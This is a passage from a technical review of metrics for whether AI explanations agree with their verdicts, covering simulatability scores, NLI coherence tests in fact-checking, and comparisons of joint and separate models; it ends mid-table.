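Each non-leaking claim here counts four times as much as a leaking one. At e-SNLI's leakage rate of 97%, a non-leaking claim would count about 32 times as much, and a few hundred unusual explanations would determine half the score. If every explanation leaks, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) notes that very frequent leakage can make the averaging ineffective.

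The non-leaking group also combines explanations too vague to suggest a verdict with ones that clearly suggest the wrong verdict, a distinction that matters when studying agreement. Contradictory explanations almost always end up in this group because a simulator that reads only the explanation will predict a different verdict from the model's.

Hase and colleagues used the score to compare two joint versions of T5. One writes its explanation without being given its own verdict, much like a system that requests the verdict and explanation separately. The other conditions its explanation on the verdict.

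| Source of explanations | SNLI: judge accuracy | SNLI: LAS | CoS-E v1.0: judge accuracy | CoS-E v1.0: LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.36 | 4.31 | 90.11 | 14.73 |
| Joint model, not given its verdict | 93.72 | −15.83 | 81.05 | −7.07 |
| Joint model, given its verdict | 99.97 | 4.34 | 92.31 | −1.31 |

The model that was given its verdict scores higher than people on judge accuracy on both datasets, but 16 points lower than them on LAS on CoS-E. The other model's negative LAS scores come from its non-leaking explanations, which tended to mislead the simulator, as one would expect if the model sometimes explained a verdict it had not chosen.

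The size of the effect is uncertain. When Hase and colleagues retrained everything with two other random seeds, the result changed from −15.83 to −5.55 and −4.66. Scores also depend on the simulator. Replacing T5 with RoBERTa, another pretrained model, changed the score of the human explanations on SNLI from 4.31 to −1.09.

Three of the researchers also acted as the simulator on 600 examples. Of the 85 examples where the explanation had misled the T5 simulator, it misled the human in only 23 and made no difference in 56. So a score of −1 is fairly weak evidence that an explanation would point a person to the wrong verdict. In a separate test, crowdworkers' ratings of explanations did not correlate with LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer.

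Leakage still affects how researchers design experiments. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* trains a simulator on explanations that mark important parts of the input, and avoids free-text explanations at test time because they could reveal the label.

### Measuring new information

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, deal with empty explanations by comparing each explanation with a deliberately empty one. If the question is where to keep mushrooms fresh and the answer is "refrigerator", the empty explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." It restates the question and the answer and adds nothing. REV then measures how much more probable the label becomes when a second model also sees the real explanation:

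REV = log p(label | empty explanation, real explanation) − log p(label | empty explanation)

The two probabilities come from separately trained models. If the label's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9, REV is about 0.59 with natural logarithms. If the real explanation adds nothing, REV is zero. If it supports a different label and the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, REV is about −0.69. Because REV uses probabilities, it can detect a small change that leaves the predicted label the same, which LAS would miss.

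Chen and colleagues compared the scores with human judgements on ECQA, a set of improved explanations for CommonsenseQA. People preferred explanations from a model that wrote its label first over those from a model that wrote its explanation first. REV ranked the two models the same way, while LAS and the score from Wiegreffe and colleagues ranked them the opposite way. On 250 explanations by GPT-3, REV matched human judgements of whether an explanation supported its label 80% of the time.

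The weakness of the method is that the empty explanation contains the label. For an entailment pair in e-SNLI, it is a sentence like "A dog running in the surf indicates a dog is at the beach", from which a model could almost certainly identify the label. If the first model gives that label a probability of 0.99, even a perfect explanation can add only 0.01. This may be why human explanations have a REV score of only 0.0752 on e-SNLI, compared with 0.7943 on ECQA. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the low score to the explanations, many of which follow templates such as "A implies B".

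The comparison with an empty explanation doesn't fully solve the leakage problem either. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested it on StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that require several facts. For a question about whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human explanation says that he is a person, horses are bigger than people and people can ride horses. The researchers replaced such explanations with "The answer is True" or "The answer is False". REV scored these bare answers higher (0.147) than the human explanations (−0.038).

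Jiang and colleagues' method looks for words that reveal the label, creates versions of the explanation with these words changed, and trains a model to predict without relying on them. It scored the human facts at 0.115 and the bare answers at 0.038. It also ranked explanations from four language models in the same order as human raters, although so did Wiegreffe and colleagues' much simpler score.

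### Testing the metrics

Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022), in *FRAME*, turned the problem round and tested the metrics. The difficulty is that nobody knows exactly how well an arbitrary explanation agrees with a verdict, so there is usually no right answer to compare a metric with. Chan and colleagues found a case where there is one. They used the verdict itself as the explanation. If the model chose "contradiction", the explanation is the word "contradiction", and no other text could agree with the verdict more closely. They then set three requirements, or axioms, for a good metric:

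- It should give its highest score to the verdict used as an explanation.
- This score should stay about the same if a paraphrase such as "The hypothesis conflicts with the premise" replaces the verdict, and change a great deal if a different label replaces it.
- This score should not depend on how accurate the model is. Chan and colleagues varied the model's size, the amount of training data and the number of wrong labels in it, and also compared the model's correct verdicts with its incorrect ones.

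The first axiom gives a high score to the same kind of explanation that Jiang and colleagues want to score near zero. Both positions are reasonable, because agreeing with a verdict and giving a reason for it are different properties. However, no single score can satisfy both positions.

Chan and colleagues tested four versions of simulatability, which differ only in the simulator. The first uses the model under test as its own simulator. The second, which follows Wiegreffe and colleagues, uses pretrained models fine-tuned to predict correct labels. The third, which is closer to the version used by Hase and colleagues, fine-tunes pretrained models to predict the tested model's verdicts. The fourth, which Chan and colleagues propose, also trains on those verdicts, but its simulators start from random parameters instead of pretrained ones. The table shows the scores when the verdict is used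 as its own explanation.

| Simulator | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | −7.27 | −34.39 | −35.63 |
| Pretrained, correct labels | −1.70 | 17.93 | 21.16 |
| Pretrained, model's verdicts | 9.10 | 18.60 | 22.17 |
| Not pretrained, model's verdicts | 54.77 | 23.83 | 23.48 |

On e-SNLI, a simulator given the verdict should repeat it every time. But a pretrained simulator trained on correct labels scores −1.70, which would normally suggest that the explanations are useless.

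The main reason is that the score has little room to rise. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so simulatability cannot exceed 100 minus the simulator's accuracy on the input alone. When the model is its own simulator, that accuracy is 100% and no explanation can score above zero. A separate pretrained T5 also has little room to improve, because T5 models get about 91% of e-SNLI labels right, so two of them will usually choose the same label. If the simulator predicts 90.9% of the verdicts from the input alone, the highest possible score is 9.10.

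The unpretrained simulator's score of 54.77 means that it predicted at most 45.2% of the verdicts from the input alone, while random guessing would get about 33%. The score is high largely because this simulator is bad at NLI, so we can infer little from it about the explanation, which is the same in every row.

Limited room for improvement does not by itself make the score negative. The room that remains is mostly on pairs where the model and the simulator choose different labels, often because the model is wrong. A simulator trained on correct labels may then override the verdict it has been given. The −1.70 is also very noisy, with a standard deviation of 8.25 over three training runs, so it is not clearly below zero.

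Headroom also explains why the pretrained metrics fail the third axiom. A good simulator already agrees with the model when the model is right, so the explanation cannot help much then, but it can help a lot when the model is wrong. On e-SNLI, the scores for correct and incorrect verdicts differed by 33 points for the pretrained simulator trained on the model's verdicts, and by less than 2 points without pretraining.

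The results on the second axiom are less favorable to the proposed metric. On both versions of CoS-E, replacing the verdict with a wrong answer changed the score by more than 80 points for the pretrained simulator trained on correct labels, but by only about 26 for the unpretrained one. The unpretrained simulator's modest CoS-E scores in the table suggest the same problem. It presumably had plenty of room to score higher, so it must often have failed to repeat an answer it had been given. On e-SNLI, the pretrained simulator trained on the model's verdicts did worst. Its score changed by just 5 points when the "explanation" named the wrong label, so a metric like that would miss many of the disagreements it is supposed to find.

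Chan and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with five people and 50 CoS-E questions. People can't unlearn English, so the researchers imitated a lack of pretraining by replacing each letter with the next one in the alphabet, which turns "hello" into "ifmmp". When the verdict served as its own explanation, the score rose from 51.6 with ordinary text to 71.6 with the cipher. Again, the score rose because the readers could no longer answer the question without the explanation, not because the explanation was any better.

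Starting a simulator from random parameters creates headroom but has a serious drawback. Recognizing that "Snowboarding is done outside" supports "entailment" requires understanding the sentence, and such a simulator may learn only which words tend to accompany which label.

Chan and colleagues conclude that future work should move beyond metrics of this kind, including their own. An explanation that just restates the verdict maximises agreement but reveals almost nothing about how the model reached it. The simulator must also differ from the model, or the explanation can't improve its predictions, but then researchers have to assume that the two reason in similar ways. The score depends on how they train the simulator, and they have no agreed way to tell which training procedures justify that assumption.

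This conclusion is convincing for faithfulness. For the narrower question of whether an explanation supports its verdict, the problem is more the subtraction than the use of prediction. A simulator given only the explanation cannot use the input to predict the verdict, so its judge accuracy is not limited by missing headroom, but this measure does penalise explanations meant to be read with the input.

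### Language models as simulators

LLMs can act as simulators without fine-tuning, and most studies from 2026 use them this way. They are also good at the tasks themselves, which leaves less room for explanations to improve their predictions. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) asked LLMs to predict the outputs of text classifiers on test sets where half of those outputs were wrong. A simulator that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, an LLM given only the task description and class names scored over 70%, so it reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

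Adding examples with explanations changed these predictions very little. Three of the four simulators improved slightly and the fourth got worse. Telling the LLM explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

One remedy is to hide the class names, so that the simulator must predict "Class_0" instead of "surgeon". Poché and colleagues found that simply naming the class, such as "surgeon", then beat every real explanation method they compared it with, although it conveys only what "Class_0" stands for and nothing about the classifier. This is equivalent to Chan and colleagues' verdict-as-explanation, and Poché and colleagues recommend including it in such tests as a warning sign. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may behave differently.

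Other studies avoid leakage by giving the simulator the model's input, verdict and explanation, then having it predict the model's verdict on a different but related input. An explanation that names the first verdict does not automatically reveal the second. But this method measures something closer to faithfulness than to label–explanation agreement, because it tests whether the explanation describes a rule that the model follows on other inputs. An explanation could perfectly support its own verdict and still fail this test.

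Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, with 7,000 pairs of questions about such things as heart disease and employees leaving their jobs. The two questions in a pair usually differed in one or two features. To allow for headroom, they divided the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

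For the 100 invented claims, this is 15/30, or 50%. Chan and colleagues' score of 9.10 could rise to as much as 100%. The correction's drawback is that a small denominator magnifies random variation.

Explanations improved accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points when averaged over five simulators, a normalised gain of 11% to 36.5%. A model's own explanations helped more than those from another model that gave the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This is good evidence that a model's explanations contain some information about that model and are not just plausible reasons for the answer.

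In roughly 6% to 15% of cases, however, the explanation led all five simulators to the wrong prediction. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. The inconsistency appeared only in a second question, where the men and women swapped places and GPT-5.2 chose to swerve.

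Another way to create headroom is to select only new questions on which the simulator and the model disagree about the correct answer. Hase and Potts (2026) do this in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, whose tests include SNLI, so that the simulator has to rely on the model's reasoning to predict what the model will do. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and LLMs as simulators and notes that a gain near zero may only mean that the simulators were already accurate without the explanation.

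Mayne and colleagues' positive result does not hold in every setting. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested ordinary explanations from two Qwen models of very different sizes on five simulators, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and found no benefit. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better, the explanations helped the weak simulators but made the strong ones less accurate. The trained models made specific, confident claims about what would change their behaviour that were often wrong. The researchers suggest that their results may differ from Mayne and colleagues' because the tasks were different.

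Fluent writing seems to do little to make an explanation useful to an LLM simulator. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), putting the input's most influential sentence into a fixed template helped an LLM predict a model's answers. Having another LLM rewrite the same kind of evidence as fluent prose produced only very small gains.

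## Scoring agreement by checking entailment and contradiction

Researchers can also score an explanation by checking whether its statements entail the claim, contradict it or contradict each other. NLI models classify these relations, so researchers can score thousands of explanations without hiring readers or training a simulator. Kotonya and Toni proposed three such metrics when they introduced PUBHEALTH, and later fact-checking studies have reused them.

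### Three kinds of coherence

Let C be the claim and E the explanation. The symbol ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail" and ¬ means "not".

strong global coherence: e ⊨ C for every sentence e in E

weak global coherence: e ⊭ ¬C for every sentence e in E

local coherence: e ⊭ ¬e′ for every two sentences e and e′ in E

An explanation is strongly coherent if every sentence in it entails the claim, and weakly coherent if no sentence contradicts the claim. It is locally coherent if no two of its sentences contradict each other. The score for each property is the percentage of explanations that have it.

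One explanation with all three properties is for the true claim that a list of chemicals accurately depicts the composition of a banana. Its single sentence says that the graphic "accurately depicts the chemicals that comprise a banana" and who made it, and it passes largely because it repeats the claim.

Kotonya and Toni describe global coherence as an explanation's suitability for both the claim and its label, but the formulas compare sentences only with the claim and leave out the verdict. This makes no difference when the verdict is "true", because an explanation that supports the claim also supports the verdict, but it matters a great deal for other verdicts.

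### False claims

One PUBHEALTH claim is that, under Obamacare, Medicare covers patients aged 76 and older only if their primary care physician admits them to hospital. The label is "false", and the journalist's explanation is that Obamacare does not require this. The explanation is correct and fits the label, but it contradicts the claim, so it fails both global tests as written.

Kotonya and Toni therefore counted the relation as neutral when the dataset labels a claim false and the explanation contradicts it. They made no matching change for an explanation that entails a false claim, because they could not verify that the entailment was related to the claim's veracity. The table shows how this exemption affects weak global coherence, and what would happen if the test used the negated claim for false labels instead.

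| Label | Explanation | Formula as written | With the exemption | With the claim negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | supports the claim | pass | pass | pass |
| True | contradicts the claim | fail | fail | fail |
| False | contradicts the claim | fail | pass | pass |
| False | supports the claim | pass | pass | fail |

Without the exemption, the test rejects explanations that agree with a "false" verdict and accepts those that conflict with it. Adding the exemption makes every explanation of a false claim pass, whatever it says. False claims make up 30% of PUBHEALTH, so a system automatically gets 30 points. Only negating the claim gives the right result in all four rows.

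The exemption does not help with strong global coherence, because a neutral sentence does not entail the claim. An explanation of a false claim can pass this test only by supporting the claim in every sentence, which it should not do.

Zarharan, Wullschleger and colleagues (2024) applied the metrics to language models in *Tell Me Why*, with the same exemption. They told a fine-tuned Vicuna-13B model that a claim was false and asked it to explain why. The claim was that the Obama administration had shut down the Amber Alert system for missing children because of a government shutdown. The model's explanation repeated the claim word for word. A sentence entails itself and does not contradict itself, so this explanation passes all three tests even though it supports the opposite label.

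These scores also differ from label–explanation agreement because the exemption depends on the dataset's label, not the system's verdict. Kotonya and Toni used separate models: a classifier chose the verdict from the claim and five selected sentences, while a summariser wrote the explanation from the whole article. The best classifier was right on 69.73% of test claims. If it called a false claim "true" and the summary contradicted the claim, the verdict and explanation would disagree, but the contradiction would still be exempt. Kotonya and Toni left generating explanations compatible with the predicted label to future work.

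Zarharan and colleagues asked models for a verdict and an explanation in one reply, but their exemption also depends on the original label. In this joint task, GPT-4, given no examples, matched the dataset's verdict for 67.3% of claims. For the other third, the coherence scores are weak evidence of whether its explanation fits the verdict it gave.

### Mixed verdicts and reasoning in steps

Negating the claim would not solve the problem for verdicts between true and false. For example, PUBHEALTH labels the claim "Expired boxes of cake and pancake mix are dangerously toxic" as "mixture". The explanation says under "What's true" that mixes containing mould can cause life-threatening allergic reactions, and under "What's false" that expired mixes are not inherently dangerous to ordinarily healthy people.

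The first statement does not entail the claim, since an expired mix need not be mouldy, so the explanation lacks strong global coherence. The second statement contradicts the claim, so the explanation also lacks weak global coherence, because the exemption covers only claims labelled false. The explanation could also fail local coherence. The two statements are compatible, but an NLI model could easily miss the difference between a mouldy mix and an expired one and judge them contradictory. The headings make this harder because "What's false", read literally, marks the sentence after it as false, although the journalist meant that sentence as the correction.

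To pass both global tests, an explanation would have to omit the evidence against the claim, and it would then no longer explain why the verdict is "mixture". AVeriTeC's verdict for conflicting evidence creates the same problem. A good explanation has to report evidence on both sides, and if it states both findings as facts, it also contradicts itself.

Strong global coherence is too strict even for true claims, because it tests whether each sentence of the explanation entails the claim on its own. *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification* (Kotonya and Toni, 2024) uses the claim that a daffodil can live for more than two years as an example. The explanation says that daffodils are perennial and that perennials live for at least two years. Neither sentence entails the claim on its own, so this ordinary two-step argument fails the test, even though an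 explanation that merely repeated the claim would pass.

For free text, that later paper reduces the three properties to a single requirement that no subset of an explanation's statements be contradictory. This is stricter than checking pairs. For example, any two of the statements "Every patient got the drug or the placebo", "Smith did not get the drug" and "Smith did not get the placebo" are compatible, but all three together are contradictory. Checking every subset also takes more computation, since ten statements form 45 pairs but over 1,000 subsets.

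Kotonya and Toni now link relevance to the model's prediction instead of the claim. In explanations with an explicit chain of reasoning, each statement should lead to the prediction, directly or through other statements. They also describe explanations built from arguments that may attack one another, which can include conflicting evidence without counting as incoherent. This suits mixed verdicts better, but the paper reports no experiments. Its formula for scoring free text also differs from its definition, because the formula checks the statements against the prediction and the input, not against each other. If the input includes the claim, a good explanation of a false claim would lose points again.

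### How well NLI models match people

Kotonya and Toni asked five people to judge explanations of 25 claims and ran three NLI models on the whole test set. *RU22Fact* (Zeng, Ding and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on a dataset of 16,033 claims about the war in Ukraine, with five people judging 100 samples. The table gives the percentage of explanations with each property according to people and according to a model both studies used, RoBERTa trained on the large NLI dataset MNLI.

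| Explanations | Strong: people | Strong: NLI | Weak: people | Weak: NLI | Local: people | Local: NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUBHEALTH, journalists | 76.80 | 2.66 | 98.40 | 87.52 | 65.60 | 54.84 |
| PUBHEALTH, summariser trained on other topics | 53.60 | 0.73 | 88.80 | 84.59 | 58.10 | 50.20 |
| PUBHEALTH, summariser trained on health claims | 60.40 | 2.48 | 76.80 | 84.04 | 59.30 | 62.43 |
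| RU22Fact, reference | 58.23 | 24.13 | 96.63 | 94.96 | 93.38 | 90.03 |
| RU22Fact, GPT-3.5 | 53.29 | 21.78 | 95.73 | 94.65 | 90.52 | 88.56 |
| RU22Fact, BART | 43.97 | 20.26 | 92.08 | 93.31 | 90.14 | 87.51 |
| RU22Fact, T5 | 40.29 | 19.46 | 91.62 | 94.26 | 90.47 | 85.41 |

Both studies conclude that NLI models approximate human judgements well for weak global and local coherence but poorly for strong global coherence. The table shows this poor match clearly on PUBHEALTH, where people judged most explanations to have strong global coherence but RoBERTa classified almost none that way.

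The NLI model may not be wrong. Only 52% of PUBHEALTH's claims are true, so people who applied the formula strictly should have passed at most about half of the journalists' explanations, unless the 25 claims were unusual. Kotonya and Toni asked them about the explanation's relevance to the claim, which is a much easier standard to meet than entailment, so the human and NLI judgments probably measured different things.

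The positive part of the conclusion is weaker than it looks, because similar averages can hide different judgements. For weak global coherence, people rated the summariser trained on health claims 12 points below the other summariser, but the two RoBERTa scores were within a point. For local coherence, people ranked the journalists first, while all three NLI models gave the summariser trained on health claims the highest score.

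The human scores are not a firm standard either. Kotonya and Toni measured agreement between annotators with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On questions with two options, such as whether any parts of the explanation contradict each other, kappa was 0.24 for the journalists' explanations and 0.06 for explanations from the summariser trained on other topics. They said that a larger human study was needed.

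In RU22Fact, RoBERTa's scores for strong coherence are less than half as high as people's, but it ranks the four sources in the same order. An NLI model can therefore be useful for comparing systems even when its percentages are unreliable. The choice of NLI model matters, though. BERT, trained on the same MNLI data, gave its highest score for strong coherence to T5, which people scored lowest. BERT also found weak global coherence in only 60.17% of the reference explanations, while RoBERTa found it in 94.96%.

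About 29% of the claims in RU22Fact are refuted, and a good explanation of a refuted claim should contradict it. Yet people found weak global coherence in 96.63% of the reference explanations, so they are unlikely to have applied the formula literally.

### Coherence scores for language models

Kotonya and Toni had not released their code, so Zarharan and colleagues wrote their own version of the metrics. They tested seven language models on PUBHEALTH, including GPT-4 and Llama-70B, and used a stronger NLI model trained on several datasets. For the joint task, a version of GPT-3.5 that had seen one example beat the journalists on all three properties:

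| Explanations | Strong | Weak | Local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 22.00 | 93.02 | 75.24 |
| GPT-3.5, one example | 28.41 | 93.75 | 98.62 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 5.19 | 90.58 | 87.50 |

Length probably explains part of the difference in local coherence. A one-sentence explanation has no sentence pairs to compare, and GPT-3.5's explanation for the Amber Alert claim was a single sentence. Suppose an NLI model wrongly reports a contradiction in 2% of pairs, independently. A consistent explanation with three sentences would then fail about 6% of the time, and one with ten sentences about 60% of the time. Local coherence also depends on the NLI model, and for one set of GPT-4 explanations it ranged from 57.31% to 82.63% across four NLI models.

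The tests for weak global and local coherence check only for contradictions, so an irrelevant explanation can pass. For example, one PUBHEALTH claim says that a supplement called InteliGEN can boost brain function. The dataset's explanation, presumably because of a data-collection error, describes holidaymakers fleeing bushfires in Australia, and the fine-tuned Vicuna model's explanation describes an earthquake in Indonesia. Neither text contradicts the claim or itself, so both should pass. Vicuna's overall score for weak global coherence in this explanation-only task was 93.99%, among the highest in the study.

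Five annotators also judged 520 of the models' explanations on seven criteria, such as whether important information was missing and which verdict the explanation suggested (a human form of simulatability). The automatic metrics correlated only weakly with these judgements. The journalists' explanations did badly here too, meeting all seven criteria in only 19.23% of cases. Half of them contained information found in neither the claim nor the article. A low coherence score for a PUBHEALTH explanation may therefore be due to the explanation rather than the metric.

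### Language models as checkers

Current language models can compare the explanation with the verdict directly, using a different rule for each verdict. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) does this for models that grade answers against a list of requirements. Under its prompt, a "true" verdict is consistent only if the explanation supports every required part, while a "false" verdict needs just one part that is missing, contradicted or insufficiently supported. This handles false verdicts correctly without negating anything. The prompt also treats explanations that are too vague as inconsistent, so a text about bushfires should fail. For scores from 0 to 10, a second version checks whether the number reasonably summarises the degree of success the explanation describes. A similar rule might work for the "mixture" label.

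A checker that measures agreement, like a simulator, should ignore whether the verdict is correct. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* tells GPT-4o to assess only whether the rationale matches the verdict, without judging the program, and to answer "consistent", "contradiction" or "unclear".

In fact-checking, *Beyond Verdicts* comes closest to this kind of test. It uses 84 false claims that misrepresent a scientific study. GPT-5 divided each explanation of an "Incorrect" verdict into lines of reasoning, one for each fallacy. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3-32B then scored whether each line was sufficient for the verdict, covering the 290 lines that the study supported and that did not match a human expert's reasoning. The combined score was "clearly sufficient" for 252 lines, "partially" for 36 and "not" for 2.

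These explanations may have been that good, but the same three models wrote and judged them, and no person scored their sufficiency. The study also examined only explanations with the correct verdict. In the same setting, the models called between 16% and 39% of the false claims "Correct", and mismatches might be more likely in the explanations for those wrong verdicts. Devasier also used a language model to look for explanations that suggest a different verdict, but did not report how often the model agreed with people.

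The available figures on human agreement come from related tasks and are low. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) asked language models and a legal expert whether passages from human rights cases supported the outcome and were sufficient for it. Kappa was 0.2 to 0.4 at best, and these values are unreliable because they come from only 30 documents. The models also often disagreed with each other about the same document.

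*LLMpedia* (2026) had people review 99 verdicts in which a language model had compared a claim with evidence. The model had labelled 33 claims as refuted, but the reviewers judged 24 to be refuted. Agreement was lowest for this label, because the reviewers and the model often differed on whether the evidence contradicted the claim or did not mention it. A checker of explanations needs to make the same distinction. E-BART's explanation about *The Millers* was that the evidence did not settle the question. A checker that mistook this for a refutation would report the wrong kind of mismatch, and would have missed the mismatch if the verdict had been "refuted".

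## Does joint training beat separate models?

An agreement score of 90%, for example, is evidence for joint training only if separate models score lower on the same test. Few studies make this comparison. Researchers more often compare verdict accuracy or how closely the explanations resemble human ones, and both can improve without the verdicts and explanations agreeing more often.

### E-BART against two BART models

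In the most direct test, Brand and colleagues compared E-BART with Separate-BART, a pair of BART models in which one outputs only a verdict and the other only an explanation. They trained all three models from the same pretrained weights on the e-FEVER examples with non-null explanations.

To measure agreement, they trained another BART model as a judge to predict the dataset's label from a claim and its reference explanation. They then gave the judge each system's own explanations and counted how often its prediction matched that system's verdict. The table also shows ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an explanation shares with the reference.

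| Measure | E-BART | Separate-BART |
|---|---|---|
| Judge matches verdict, "not enough info" claims excluded | 91.8 | 90.4 |
| Judge matches verdict, all claims | 86.8 | 85.8 |
| Verdict accuracy, "not enough info" claims excluded | 87.2 | 88.1 |
| Verdict accuracy, all claims | 78.2 | 78.9 |
| ROUGE-1 | 73.6 | 73.1 |

E-BART was slightly more consistent than Separate-BART but slightly less accurate. Out of 1,000 claims, the judge would disagree with about 132 of E-BART's verdicts and 142 of Separate-BART's.

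The choice of test claims probably doesn't explain this one-point gap. If removing null explanations shrank the test data in the same proportion as the training data, about 14,400 claims remained, and randomly choosing that many claims would usually produce a smaller gap. Random variation in training is a bigger worry. In *MEVER*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) ran their joint fact-checking model three times on each of several tasks, and the standard deviation of its verdict score ranged from 0.1 to 2.1 points. Brand and colleagues report no repeated runs and no significance test for this comparison. Their only significance test checks whether people judge claims better with E-BART's explanations than without them, and participants never saw Separate-BART's explanations.

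The training settings also differed. Because of memory limits and problems with convergence, the separate verdict model updated its parameters after every 32 examples, while E-BART did so after every four. This might account for some of the difference in accuracy.

The judge also makes mistakes, but random mistakes would make the gap look smaller. On a two-way task, a judge that mislabeled a random 5% of explanations would shrink any true gap by a tenth. A more serious problem is that the judge also receives the claim, which may let it predict the verdict when an explanation is vague. Brand and colleagues don't report how often the judge predicts the right label from the reference explanations, so it is unclear what score a perfectly consistent system would get.

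Even if the gap is real, shared training may not be the cause. E-BART computes its verdict after writing the explanation and has access to that text, whereas Separate-BART's verdict model never receives an explanation, so the two systems differ in both training and input. Access to the other output may matter more, since the one of Hase and colleagues' two joint T5 models that was given its own verdict had the higher judge accuracy. A fairer comparison would pit E-BART against a separate verdict model that takes the separate explanation model's output as input.

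Brand and colleagues say their result provides some evidence for joint models but is not conclusive proof. A later version of the work, *A Neural Model to Jointly Predict and Explain Truthfulness of Statements* (Roitero, Soprano and Demartini, 2022), repeats the conclusion that joint generation gives more coherent outputs.

### How often separate models agree anyway

It may seem surprising that two models trained separately agree on 90% of claims, but much of this follows from their accuracy. Suppose that on a two-way task the verdict is right 88% of the time, the explanation also points to the right verdict 88% of the time, and their errors are independent:

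both right: 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.774

both wrong: 0.12 × 0.12 = 0.014

agreement: 0.774 + 0.014 ≈ 0.79

The models agree on 79% of claims without any connection between them. (Being wrong together counts as agreement because a two-way task has only one wrong answer.)

Errors are rarely independent, because some claims are harder than others. If both models always get the same 76% of claims right and guess on the other 24%, each is still right 88% of the time. But they now also agree on 88% of claims, the shared 76% plus half of the rest.

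Agreement is higher still if the hard claims are misleading. If 15% of claims each lead a model to the wrong answer four times out of five, and the models always get the rest right, accuracy is again 88%. Agreement is now

0.85 + 0.15 × (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.95

These imaginary models share only the claims they find difficult. Separate-BART's two models also share pretrained weights, evidence and training claims, so a score of 90.4% is unremarkable. If each output were right 88% of the time, this score would mean that the explanation supported the wrong verdict on 60% of the claims where the verdict label was wrong.

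The same calculation for all three labels gives an expected agreement of about 64%, given 78.9% accuracy and independent errors split evenly between the two wrong labels. Separate-BART reached 85.8%, about 21 points more, and E-BART was one point higher than that. These estimates are rough because they assume that explanations are as accurate as verdicts, which Brand and colleagues did not measure. The "two-way" figures are also approximate, because the models could still answer "not enough info" after the researchers excluded claims with that label.

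The claims a model gets wrong would be a better test. If verdict and explanation errors are independent and the explanation is right 88% of the time, it will support a wrong verdict in only 12% of cases, compared with 100% if it always follows the verdict. On claims the model gets right, the figures are 88% and 100%, so an overall score based mostly on correct verdicts hides most of the difference.

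### Recovering the correct answer from T5's explanations

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared a joint T5 model, which writes its verdict and then its explanation, with a T5 model trained only to write explanations. They gave explanations from each source to a third T5 model, which had learned to predict the correct label from human explanations. This third model did not see the original question or sentence pair, though for CoS-E it did see the answer choices. The last two rows of the table show the verdict accuracy of the joint model and of a T5 model trained only on verdicts.

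| Correct labels (%) | e-SNLI | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered from human explanations | 97.67 | 84.84 | 68.63 |
| Recovered from the joint model's explanations | 90.52 | 62.00 | 53.15 |
| Recovered from the explanation-only model's explanations | 89.11 | 53.47 | 45.45 |
| Joint model's own verdicts | 90.81 | 64.84 | 55.61 |
| Verdict-only model's verdicts | 90.95 | 69.16 | 61.75 |

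The joint model's explanations were about 8 points better on each version of CoS-E but only slightly better on e-SNLI. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest this is because e-SNLI has about 549,000 training examples and only three labels, so a model can learn which features go with each label from the many explanations for it, even if it never sees the label itself. CoS-E v1.0 has only 7,610 training examples, and the possible answers change from question to question.

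However, like Wiegreffe and colleagues' other score, these numbers depend on the correct label, not the one the model chose, so they measure quality more than agreement. On CoS-E v1.0, the joint model's verdict was right for 64.84% of questions and its explanation pointed to the right answer for 62.00%. Agreement could be as high as 97% if these were nearly the same questions and the outputs also made the same errors, or as low as 27% if the two sets of questions overlapped as little as possible.

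The explanation-only model shows the problem even more clearly, since it has no verdict to agree with. In an explain-then-predict pipeline, the label-predicting model would supply the verdict, and if it also acted as the judge, agreement would be 100% by construction. The pipeline would therefore rank first on agreement, although its explanations recover fewer correct answers.

Wiegreffe and colleagues did not measure agreement between the verdict-only and explanation-only models, but their figures limit how high it could be. On CoS-E v1.0, the verdict-only model is right on 69.16% of questions, while the explanation-only model's explanations lead the label-predicting model to the right answer on 53.47%. The two must therefore differ on at least 15.7% of questions and can agree on at most about 84%. The joint model's verdicts and explanations, judged the same way, could agree on up to 97%.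 Joint training could therefore have a large advantage, but these figures don't establish that it does.

The joint model produced better explanations, but its verdicts were less accurate than the verdict-only model's, by 4.3 points on CoS-E v1.0 and 6.1 on v1.11, though only 0.1 on e-SNLI. A developer who cares mainly about the verdict might reasonably prefer separate models.

### Less overlap but better ratings

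For the PolitiFact claims in LIAR-PLUS, the trade-off was reversed. Atanasova and colleagues' joint model selected explanations less similar to the journalists' justifications than a separate model did, but its verdicts were slightly better. Its macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the six labels, was 0.323, compared with 0.313 for the separate verdict model. Three annotators also ranked the two models' and the journalists' explanations of 40 claims, without knowing which was which. In the ranking rows, lower numbers are better.

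| Measure of explanations | Separate model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
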